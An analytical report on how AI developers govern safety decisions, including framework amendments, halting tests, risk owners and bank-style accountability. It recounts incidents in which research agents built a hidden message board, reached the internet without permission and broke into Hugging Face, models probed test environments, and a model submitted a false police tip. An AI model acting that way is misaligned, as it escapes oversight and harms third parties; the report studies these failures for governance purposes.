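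A company that has just discovered weaknesses in its research systems has good reason to fix them before writing a general rule, and it would write a better rule after seeing which fixes worked. Astra may have had better safeguards in September than an updated framework would have required in July.

The disadvantage is that nobody outside OpenAI can tell who controls the new requirements. Version 2 doesn't specify where the company must set out the safeguards that would let development continue past the Critical threshold, or who must approve them. If the August requirements count as an amendment, the SAG should have reviewed them and the chief executive should have approved them. If they are ordinary working rules, the research and security teams may have set them and might be able to relax them.

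No evidence shows that unclear authority caused the delay in rewriting the framework. Version 2 identifies who approves amendments, and nobody has described a draft being held up by a disagreement over who should decide. OpenAI may have been surprised by how fast its models improved, or may have wanted to finish testing its safeguards first. Updating the framework may also have been nobody's job until Astra made it urgent. The missing date and owner are consistent with that last explanation but don't prove it.

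### A second set of rules at OpenAI

OpenAI has a different procedure for amending its Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026. Proposals can come from the SAG, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. The legal function oversees the process and determines which updates are needed to keep the framework adequate.

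OpenAI has an "update and approval process" for its safety rules but doesn't name anyone who approves the updates. It presents material changes to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the directors of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight", which could mean that they vote on the changes or are only told about them. If the general counsel proposed relaxing a security requirement and the chief information security officer objected, the legal function would run the discussion. It is unclear whether the legal function could also make the decision or would have to ask the chief executive.

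It makes sense to give lawyers a large part in a document meant to satisfy the law, but they are less obviously the right people to judge whether a test for hacking ability is strict enough. OpenAI also has up to 30 days after a material update to publish the changes and its reasons, so it could launch a model under a new rule before the public had seen the rule, which Anthropic's policy does not permit.

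OpenAI's two frameworks overlap. The highest level of hacking ability in the Frontier Governance Framework has almost the same definition as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework. If the chief executive approved a new definition of Critical, the other definition would stay the same until somebody changed it separately. Testers might then find that a model met one definition but not the other.

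The Frontier Governance Framework also relies on the Preparedness Framework to set out who governs deployment, so an amendment to the Preparedness Framework could change who makes decisions under both. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the Irish directors would have to be told about such an amendment. The arrangement is only about six months old, and there is no public example of it causing a delay or an early launch.

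### Learning from experience or making room for a launch

Companies have good reasons to change their safety rules often. Anthropic found that the thresholds it had set in advance were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. A company that did not adjust its rules in these conditions would spend its time on tests that no longer measured anything important.

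Critics of the changes mostly focus on what the new rules allow. When OpenAI published version 2 of its framework, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". This makes the change sound larger than it was, because the two versions' ratings measure different things. Under the old system, OpenAI repeated its tests on the model with safeguards in place, an approach it later called flawed. In version 2, "High" describes what a model can do before safeguards.

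The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new version clearer and better on the dangers of using misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that OpenAI had generally not specified how confident it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A company with loose enough rules never needs to amend them before a launch, so counting amendments would make it look more principled than a company that writes strict rules and has to revise them.

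Strict rules can also make safety work happen sooner. Anthropic says that treating ASL-3 safeguards as a launch requirement pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous requests. Staff are less likely to make that effort if they expect the company to relax a requirement it can't meet. This is the best argument against changing the rules often, and it applies even when each change is sensible.

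A waiting period would address much of the concern about timing. If amendments that loosened a rule took effect only after 30 days, the May 2025 security change would have applied from June 13. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard for Claude Opus 4, postpone the launch or admit a breach. The public would then have learned whether the old rule was preventing the release. Tighter rules could still take effect immediately, though someone would have to decide whether each amendment loosened or tightened a rule.

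### The six-week delay and the 14-day wait

Some of the most important recent restraints are not amendments to the safety rules. On November 30, 2026, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was proposing new legislation, Anthropic announced that it was delaying training by six weeks. It also announced that it would wait 14 days before letting new models help build their successors.

The delay applied to pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. The Greek technology site InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that Anthropic described the decision as independent of any safety incidents. By that account, the delay was deliberate, and nothing suggests it resulted from confusion about who could start the training.

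Neither measure seems to be in the RSP yet. Version 3.4, from July, contains no such rules, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a later version by early December. The announcement was only days old then, so this isn't much of a criticism yet. Anthropic has twice produced a new version within 27 days of the previous one, so it could add both measures before the six weeks are over.

The 14-day wait would benefit most from being written into the safety rules. A six-week delay ends on its own, but the wait is meant to apply to every new model, and each time somebody will have a reason to shorten it. The wait would also fill a gap in the current rules, which allow Anthropic to start using a model internally before publishing a risk analysis.

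The wait's formal status determines how hard it is to lift. If Anthropic added it to the RSP, removing it would require the board's approval, consultation with the LTBT and an entry in the change log. If Anthropic described the wait as a safeguard in a Risk Report, the company could depart from it but would have to report any noteworthy change, generally in a later Risk Report. If the wait remains only an announced practice, the chief executive could presumably end it at any time.

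Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, but it did not specify who can order or end a pause. Suppose a research manager wants to use a new model on the ninth day because a competitor has just released a better one. The RSO approves "relevant" development decisions and might regard this as one of them. But the manager might treat the wait as an ordinary scheduling matter and ask the head of research instead, which the RSP does not clearly rule out.

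## Halting a model or a test, and getting the warning to someone who can

Permission to pause is useful only if someone notices a reason to use it. Different people often notice that a model is misbehaving, judge whether the problem is serious, get the warning to someone with the authority to act, stop the activity, and later decide when it may resume.

A failed halt is harder to spot than a failed launch, because a product team will complain the same day if an approval goes missing, but nobody has a reason to look for a lost warning while work continues as before. The risk of failure also grows with each step. If each of the four steps before the restart works 90% of the time, and failures are independent, the activity stops only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

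### From late May to July 20

The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems is the best-documented case of a slow halt. Most of what the public knows about the staff's response comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026).

In May, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. For many of the training tasks, it had not enabled internet access or communication between agents. But the agents began leaving each other messages in shared software, and by May 26 some had reached the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and agents going online without permission. OpenAI has not identified the team or said whether it told anyone.

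On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Responders traced the activity to agents that were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym and using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

A week later, the agents were so active that the shared software failed. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the software. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and testing resumed on July 7. The people leading the response did not know about the message board, although the on-call staff had identified it eight days before OpenAI opened the incident.

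By July 8 the agents were communicating again, and on July 11 they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. On July 19 another alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that its agents had obtained and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

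| Date | Who knew what | What happened next | Days since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team had seen the message board and disallowed internet access | The activity continued | – |
| June 27 | On-call staff had linked an alert to the hacking test and the message board | They advised that the test need not stop | 32 |
| July 5 | Responders knew that agents had taken over shared software; their leaders did not know about the message board | OpenAI opened a security incident and took the software offline | 8 |
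| July 7 | No known change | Testing resumed | 2 |
| July 19 | Security staff had a new alert about the research network | OpenAI began stopping the tests | 12 |
| July 20 | OpenAI knew that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | It told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running | 1 |

About 55 days passed between the first sighting and the discovery. The break-in began 46 days after that sighting, 14 days after the June alert and four days after testing resumed.

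Nobody at OpenAI knowingly stopped the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 700 agents took part. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, and the investigators did not know why so many ended then.

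Stopping everything took time, even after July 20. OpenAI had shut down nearly all work involving the family of research models by July 23, and it stopped training and running the main one on July 25. On July 29 it shut down another version it had missed. Even someone with clear authority to halt a model may not know everywhere it is running.

### What the investigations left out

METR's report does little to show who should have acted. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on what the agents did between July 7 and July 13. The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR said that nothing important to its conclusions had been removed except where noted. The investigators acknowledged that they made some drafting and redaction decisions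 partly out of concern that a harsh process might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

The account of who knew what therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI, which did not name the people who handled the warnings or publish their messages. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, criticised OpenAI for leaving out the instructions its researchers had given the agents. The unpublished staff messages matter more for this section, because they might show whether anyone asked in May or June who could stop a test.

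The account was incomplete in other ways. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* described evidence that agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and tested the site as early as May 13. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the May 13 event, but researchers told Reuters that the activity seemed to go further than OpenAI had reported.

OpenAI has been inconsistent about how much the early signs should have mattered. Its technical report says some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", but a blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should" instead of "could". With "should", OpenAI admits a mistake rather than only that things might have gone differently.

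### Monitoring, severity and authority

For the first 40 of the 55 days, the activity continued even though people at OpenAI had seen signs of the problem. Testing then stopped for two days. It resumed for the last 13, when OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking another company.

Poor monitoring explains most of those last 13 days. OpenAI did not run its automated monitors of agents' written reasoning on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

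The weak monitoring may have been a choice. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, New York Times, 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

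If this account is right, the warning reached people with authority, who rejected it. That would be a bad decision rather than a confused one. The employees were anonymous, but the reporters saw the messages. It is less clear whether the monitoring the employees wanted would have caught what happened in July.

People noticed the problem in both May and June, so a monitoring failure can't explain the first 40 days. In June, the on-call staff seem to have misjudged how serious it was. They investigated the alert, understood much of what was happening, and thought the test could continue. This mistake may be easier to make in a hacking test, because everyone expects the agents to try to break into something.

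The staff may also have been unsure of their authority. OpenAI's technical report states that they "advised" that stopping was not required, while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they "determined" this. If they were only advising, someone else had the authority to decide, and OpenAI has not identified that person. An engineer who doubts she is allowed to stop another team's expensive test has a reason to conclude that it doesn't need stopping.

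In the clearest failure, the internal team and the on-call staff had both seen the message board by July 5, but the leaders handling the incident did not know about it. OpenAI explains that behaviour such as agents leaving each other notes does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Researchers might see it as a security problem, while security staff see it as an odd research result, and each group might expect the other to report it.

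OpenAI's planned changes suggest that authority had been unclear too. It intends to specify which teams must respond to misbehaving models and to "clarify decision rights" for stopping an activity, isolating systems and approving a restart. This is only moderate evidence, because companies often rewrite their procedures after an incident, whatever caused it. Employees told Frenkel and colleagues that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. That doesn't establish whether either had to approve stopping a research test, or whether the on-call staff could stop one themselves.

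It is harder still to show that confusion over responsibility changed the date. Testing stopped on July 5, but the break-in still happened six days later because testing resumed before anyone had dealt with the agents' ability to communicate. A halt by the on-call staff on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, would have helped only if whoever approved the restart had known about the message board.

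A halt in late May might have achieved more. The model that carried out most of the attack trained while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, so each week of delay may have made the model more prone to doing so.

OpenAI's own account is evidence that poor monitoring, misjudged severity and lost information were causes. Unclear authority could plausibly explain some of the misjudgment and lost information, but nobody has published the messages needed to establish this.

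### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

OpenAI's 30-minute rule addresses the kind of decision that went wrong in June. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and whoever is paged may end the experiment at once. OpenAI expects a pause if the safety, security and research teams "cannot conclusively determine" in time that the alert is false.

In June, the staff asked whether the activity was serious enough to stop. Under the new rule, they would ask whether the alert was false. The agents really were doing something suspicious, so the staff would have had to pause the test even if they thought the activity was harmless. This is the rule's best feature, because tired staff no longer have to judge how much a strange event matters.

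Someone still has to judge severity earlier, when deciding which alerts trigger the rule. OpenAI was still developing its severity levels in August. The June alert came from an ordinary security tool and might have fallen below the top level. In late May, people noticed the problem themselves, so the 30-minute period might never have started. OpenAI plans for its new procedure to cover problems that employees notice as well as automated alerts.

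Thirty minutes would probably have been fast enough in July, when the agents took just under 13 hours to go from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to controlling several. But OpenAI has a separate goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying, so if a severe alert used up both periods, the activity could continue for an hour. An hour could matter, because METR found that more than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message. It would still be a great improvement on the 22 days between the alerts of June 27 and July 19.

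The rule will also stop some harmless tests. Suppose the monitors send ten severe alerts a week, nine of them false, and staff can clear six of the nine within half an hour. Staff will then pause three harmless tests a week. A research manager with a launch date may push for a looser reading of "conclusively", and staff who have seen many false alarms may agree.

A more basic weakness is that a test keeps running if staff are paged and nobody answers, even though OpenAI expects them to pause if they are unsure. The company is working on software that would end a test when staff do not respond quickly.

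Anthropic already uses the opposite order for some dangers. In August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described an automated system that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The system blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a human, who no longer has to decide in the middle of the night whether to stop the task. But if the system fails to recognise an escape, it won't stop the task or alert anyone, so staff still need to be able to stop tests themselves.

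### Which of the three teams acts

OpenAI's rule gives the same job to three teams. Suppose a monitor pages one engineer from each team at 3 a.m. The research engineer, who knows the test, replies at 3:10 that the alert is probably a quirk. The security engineer is still reading the logs, and the safety engineer assumes the other two are handling it. At 3:30 the test is still running, even though nobody has shown that the alert is false.

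All three engineers had the authority to stop it, but none had a duty to do so that the other two did not share. This is the volunteer's dilemma again. Pausing may also annoy the researchers whose work it interrupts, and the person who pauses bears most of that annoyance.

The rule is also unclear about what happens when the teams disagree. If the research engineer is certain that the alert is false and the safety engineer is not, it is debatable whether the teams have "determined" anything. A literal reading favours pausing, because the teams have not reached a conclusion together. But the research engineer could reasonably think the team that knows the test best can clear an alert by itself. OpenAI could fix this by letting any one team pause the activity and requiring all three to agree before it continues.

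A separate rule for restarts is at least as important as the 30-minute limit, because the July break-in followed a restart by people who lacked information that their colleagues had. In August, OpenAI promised clearer rules about who can approve a restart, but did not name anyone. The rules could require the approver to ask everyone who had investigated earlier alerts what they had found. On July 7, the approver would then have had to talk to the on-call staff from June 27.

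### The Preparedness Framework's fast track

Under the fast track in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff can ask the Safety Advisory Group to consider a report urgently if a risk of severe harm develops quickly. The group's chair should also coordinate with the company's leaders on any immediate response.

The fast track speeds up advice, whereas the 30-minute rule leads directly to a pause. The fast track has no time limit, and OpenAI does not specify what happens to the activity while the SAG considers the report. Somebody also has to request it, and the on-call staff in June would have had no reason to, because they didn't think the test needed to stop. In OpenAI's account of the incident, the SAG appears only as a reviewer of the later investigation and repairs.

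The fast track is better suited to harder questions, such as whether new evidence about a model's abilities justifies withdrawing it from millions of customers. Three on-call engineers should probably not decide that in half an hour. But the two procedures could conflict. If the engineers pause a test at 3:30 a.m. and the SAG takes up the matter at nine, it is unclear whether the research team can restart the test at eight if it believes it has found a harmless explanation.

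### Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's delays that summer came mainly from failing to notice problems. Anthropic began reviewing the records of its hacking tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. It stopped all such tests the same day, after finding cases in which its model Claude might have reached the internet. The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone undiscovered for at least 84 days.

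The review did not find another kind of incident that had happened the previous week. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene. The page had not described a suspect. The tip was marked as spam in police records and never reached investigators.

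Claude had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The model therefore did something its instructions didn't cover on a real website, and nobody was watching closely enough to notice.

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7, nine days after that. The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable, though 81 days is closer to three months. Almost 90% of the delay passed before Anthropic knew there was anything to report.

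Anthropic had checked for misbehaviour during that time. The checks it described in August covered recent evaluations of unreleased models, and looked for models escaping from test environments or exploiting mistakes in how staff had set them up. Claude Haiku 4.5 was already on sale and had permission to visit websites, so those checks would probably have missed it.

The nine days between discovery and notification are harder to explain. Anderson (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, that Anthropic also briefed the White House and notified every government agency affected by similar incidents. Preparing the briefing and notices may have taken several days. Anthropic's staff may also have been unsure who should call the police, but no published evidence suggests this.

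According to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic ended the automated process that had sent the tip, added a validation step for future tests, and said it was changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reported that Anthropic also extended an existing ban on live internet access to all its internal evaluations. Under that ban, a model in an evaluation cannot send a form to a real website unless somebody first restores its access.

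## Naming one owner and writing down everyone else's part

By early July 2026, several people at OpenAI had seen the agents' secret message board, but none of them had the job of responding to it. A common proposal for preventing this is to name one person to answer for each decision and each serious risk, and to write down what everyone else may do.

The owner of a launch decision says yes or no and has nothing more to do until the next launch. A risk owner, by contrast, is a named person answerable for keeping one risk within agreed limits, including between launches. The owner of biological risk, for example, would follow the test scores, check that the filters still worked, and notice if customers had found a way around one of them. The company would still have to specify whether this person could block a launch or only advise against it.

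Naming an owner avoids the volunteer's dilemma because the company chooses the volunteer in advance. AI agent teams with a safety lead had better results, which also gives the idea some support.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer's six duties

Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as GovAI notes. In version 3.4, Anthropic lists six duties for the RSO, and allows for others:

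1. proposing updates to the policy when it needs them
2. approving relevant decisions about developing or deploying models
3. reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy
4. overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources
5. receiving and dealing with reports that the company may have broken the policy
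6. making judgment calls about what the policy means and how it applies

The duty to review contracts could have helped in a case like Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. A contract could have specified whether a small test in one country counted as a release and who had to approve it. An officer who reads partnership contracts before the company signs them is well placed to insist on such a clause.

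The duty to oversee resources is weaker than it sounds, because the policy doesn't specify who decides when the RSO and the finance department disagree. For example, the RSO might think the biology testers need ten more people while the finance department offers three.

The last two duties can conflict. An employee might report a breach to the RSO, who could reply that the policy, properly interpreted, allows what happened. Anthropic has partly dealt with this. Staff can also report to at least one executive who does not work under the RSO, and if the complaint is about the RSO, one of the possible recipients must be a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including those that turn out to be wrong. In March 2026 Anthropic also published rules that let staff make informal inquiries about possible breaches, which should help those who aren't sure whether they have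 seen one.

The RSO owns the policy as a whole. Anthropic leaves the assessment of particular risks to its "internal subject matter experts" and doesn't promise that each risk will have its own owner.

### Named managers in British banks

The most developed version of the idea comes from British banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making". It concluded in 2013 that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Both quotations appear in the *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.

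The Senior Managers Regime began in March 2016. The PRA or its sister regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), must approve people before they take senior roles at a bank, such as running its finances or chairing its risk committee. Each senior manager has a Statement of Responsibilities, which sets out what they answer for. The bank also draws up a Management Responsibilities Map, a single document describing all its management arrangements. It must assign certain responsibilities to someone, including those for its culture, its handling of whistleblowers and its use of outside suppliers. An examiner can use these documents to check for duties that appear on nobody's statement, or on two people's.

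When UK bank supervisors find a problem, they increasingly ask the bank to name the senior manager who will fix it. Sam Woods, the head of the Prudential Regulation Authority, said in 2018 that they would ask "which senior manager is on the hook". If AI developers had a similar regime, a supervisor who learned that a company was not monitoring its hacking tests would expect the company to name the senior manager who will fix that.

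The PRA's evaluation was favourable. In its survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms thought the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. About 70% of the PRA's own supervisors had found that it helped them hold individuals to account. The PRA admitted that a survey of firms by their regulator needs careful interpretation. Reid objected in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample was less than 10% of the 1,500 firms covered. The bigger problem is that few banks would want to tell their regulator that its flagship reform has failed. The sample size matters less, because 120 well-chosen firms can be informative.

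The Banking Standards Board separately surveyed employees on whether senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence, since employees had less reason to please the PRA. But the range of staff surveyed also widened over those years, and attitudes might have improved without the regime.

Punishment seems to have played little part in whatever the regime achieved. Between January 2016 and the evaluation, the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals, and most of the enforcement cases it had completed concerned breaches of older rules. Firms reported disciplining senior managers 16 times in about four and a half years, across roughly 7,850 senior posts. The PRA attributed most of the success to managers having a clear view of their responsibilities. Some firms also said the regime had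 improved handovers between senior staff. These figures don't measure whether banks made decisions sooner.

The government now thinks the regime is too burdensome, and it and the regulators aim to halve the burden. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out plans to repeal the detailed legal requirements for Statements of Responsibilities and let the regulators write their own. Firms had complained about having to update the statements for temporary delegations, interim cover and changes in who reports to whom. Other respondents warned that cutting the number of senior roles too far could leave risks without an owner or overload the people who remained.

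According to Chambers' *Financial services spotlight April SMCR reforms*, firms now have up to six months to tell the regulators about changes to their statements and maps. That may be reasonable for a bank whose finance chief stays for years, but an owner at an AI company can come and go within six months. At an AI company, a risk often loses its owner through the kind of minor change that banks find tedious to record.

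### Losing the owner in a reorganisation

Much of what outsiders know about changes in who was responsible for safety at OpenAI before 2026 comes from Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter. OpenAI did not publicly announce the first two changes of leader on its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Officer alongside a new version of its policy, and Silicon Republic's *Anthropic updates policy to address AI risks* reported the change.

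| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | OpenAI | Aleksander Mądry moved from head of preparedness to work on AI reasoning, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, replaced Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer, as RSO |
| About March 2025 | OpenAI | Candela left the post to work on healthcare, and several teams shared the preparedness work |
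| February 2026 | OpenAI | Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic as head of preparedness |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left, and Scandinaro moved to work on AI that improves itself |

OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced a new head of preparedness for most of the year between Candela and Scandinaro. A former employee told Obsolete that, even from inside the company, it had been impossible to tell what OpenAI had promised "or who was working on it". This is close to the first condition for unclear responsibility, that staff could not have said who was in charge. But it is one anonymous recollection and isn't about any particular launch.

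In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biological risk and for hacking, according to The Next Web's summary of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

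"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web. The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same statement. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web updated its article on August 18.

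In both accounts, each main risk has its own leader. The accounts differ on whether those leaders still form a team, but it matters more whether anyone looks at all the risks together. Suppose a new model has borderline scores for both hacking and biology, and each leader is satisfied because they expect a monitoring system to catch misuse. Somebody has to notice that both are relying on the same system, and that it can't handle twice the alerts. If OpenAI's account is right, that person is presumably Jain.

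OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the Safety Advisory Group the job of judging whether a model has reached a critical threshold, and gives the chief executive the launch decision. The Next Web wrote of the threshold judgment that "a named team owned that call" under the old structure, which overstates the team's power. The reorganisation therefore did not remove a published right to stop a model.

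There are reasonable arguments for spreading the work out. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". The Next Web noted that a central team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them. But if the work is spread out, a risk leader may report to someone who wants to release the model. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace Heidecke.

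Reorganisations also leave written rules out of date. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, listed the Head of Preparedness among those who could propose changes. About two months later Scandinaro moved on, and the company doesn't seem to have named a successor. This has little practical effect, because five other officers or groups and the executive leadership can also propose changes.

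The same framework names two companies as responsible for managing risk, OpenAI OpCo for Californian law and OpenAI Ireland for European rules. Naming a company keeps the responsibility in place when people leave, but staff still need to know which person to call in an emergency. The framework also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. The spokesperson's list of leaders, which may have been incomplete, included no one for manipulation or for the parts of loss of control unrelated to self-improvement.

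The reorganisation did not stop OpenAI from slowing Astra's development in August. It is more likely to have affected the overdue update to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI was still rewriting on August 18 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Candela had been closely involved in writing the previous version, and Scandinaro left the same post just before OpenAI needed the next one. The vacancy may have slowed the work, but no published evidence shows that it did.

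### RACI and RAPID

Many companies record assignments in a chart. In a RACI chart, the responsible person does the work, the accountable person answers for the result, consulted people give their views beforehand, and informed people are told afterwards. RAPID, the method in Rogers and Blenko's guide for Bain, assigns people to recommend, agree, perform, give input and decide, although performing comes last.

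The two methods would describe the imagined March launch of the biology-capable model like this:

| Part in the launch | RACI | RAPID |
|---|---|---|
| Head of product writes the plan | Responsible | Recommend |
| Safety panel gives advice | Consulted | Input |
| Head of security can block | No letter of its own | Agree |
| Chief executive approves | Accountable | Decide |
| Engineers switch the model on | Responsible | Perform |
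| Board can reverse the approval | No letter of its own | No letter of its own |

RACI's main fault here is that it has no letter for someone who can block a decision. Whoever fills in the chart will probably mark the head of security as consulted, which reduces their veto to advice. "Responsible" and "accountable" also mean nearly the same thing in ordinary English, so two people can read the same chart and each conclude that the other makes the final decision. People may also be tempted to consult everyone out of politeness, and a launch with fourteen consulted people can stall while the head of product waits for the last three to reply.

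RAPID includes a veto, but the person who decides also settles any unresolved objection. In the March launch, the chief executive would therefore rule on the head of security's objection to a plan the chief executive wanted to approve. This defeats the purpose of a security block, though it may be fine for setting the price of a drug. Companies can also give too many people the right to agree. With the imperfect reviewers from the earlier example, requiring five approvals instead of three would cut the share of sound models released from 73% to 59%.

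Neither method requires a deadline, a deputy or a default action. OpenAI could have had a complete RACI chart on June 27, with one person accountable for stopping tests, and the test would still have continued if that person had been asleep.

There is little evidence that either method speeds up decisions, apart from the drug-company story in Bain's guide. RACI may be popular only because the charts are easy to draw, and no published study seems to have compared similar teams with and without them. A large company could run such a comparison fairly cheaply by giving charts to half its product teams at random, then measuring how many days each decision took and how often somebody had to reopen it.

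### An imagined developer's assignments

The following table is an example for an imaginary developer. If the decider is away, the deputy decides. If neither has answered by the deadline, the default applies. The person or body in the last column settles disputes between the decider and anyone who objects.

| Decision | Decider | Deputy | Adviser | Blocker | Deadline | Default | Tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
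| Continue a training run | Head of research | Deputy head of research | Safety panel | Safety officer | 2 days after each round of tests | Training pauses | Chief executive |
| Use a model internally | Safety officer | Deputy safety officer | Safety panel | Head of security | 5 working days after the request | Staff get no access | Chief executive |
| Release a model | Chief executive | Chief operating officer | Safety panel | Safety officer | 5 working days after the latest test report | Model waits | Board's safety committee, within 3 days |
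| Change a safety rule | Board | Board's safety committee | Safety officer | None | 30 days after the proposal | Old rule stays | Board chair |
| Halt something running | Safety officer | On-call engineer | Whoever raised the alarm | None | 30 minutes after the alarm | Software stops it | Board's safety committee, within 3 days; it stays off meanwhile |

A real version would give a person's name beside each title. The board decides by vote, so the chair's name would go in its row, and the chair would be responsible for holding the vote on time.

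Suppose the developer plans to release a model on a Thursday, and the chief executive approved the launch the week before. On Tuesday afternoon, a tester finds that the model gives much better advice on growing viruses than earlier tests suggested. The finding goes into a new test report, and the chief executive has five working days to respond to it.

The table doesn't specify whether last week's approval still counts after a new report. If it does, the model goes on sale on Thursday unless the safety officer blocks it. If the report cancels the approval, the model waits until the chief executive approves it again. The developer's rules should state which applies, and for a product that might help someone grow a virus, a new report should cancel the approval. This will delay some launches over results that turn out to be harmless. The developer should also require testers to send worrying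 results to the owner of biological risk the same day, since naming a decider doesn't help if that person never hears about the result.

Suppose the chief executive approves the launch again, this time with an extra filter, and the safety officer blocks it because the filter is too weak. The board's safety committee then has three days to settle the matter, and the company doesn't release the model in the meantime. Anthropic's policy doesn't include a tie-break like this.

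The committee sides with the chief executive. Six weeks later customers find a way past the filter, and the safety officer wants to withdraw the model. Withdrawal counts as a halt, so the safety officer can switch the model off immediately, and it stays off while the chief executive appeals to the committee. If the model earns $2 million a day and the committee takes the full three days, a mistaken withdrawal costs $6 million in sales, and the safety officer will know this beforehand. The developer might do better to let the safety officer block biology questions immediately but leave full withdrawal to the committee, except in an emergency.

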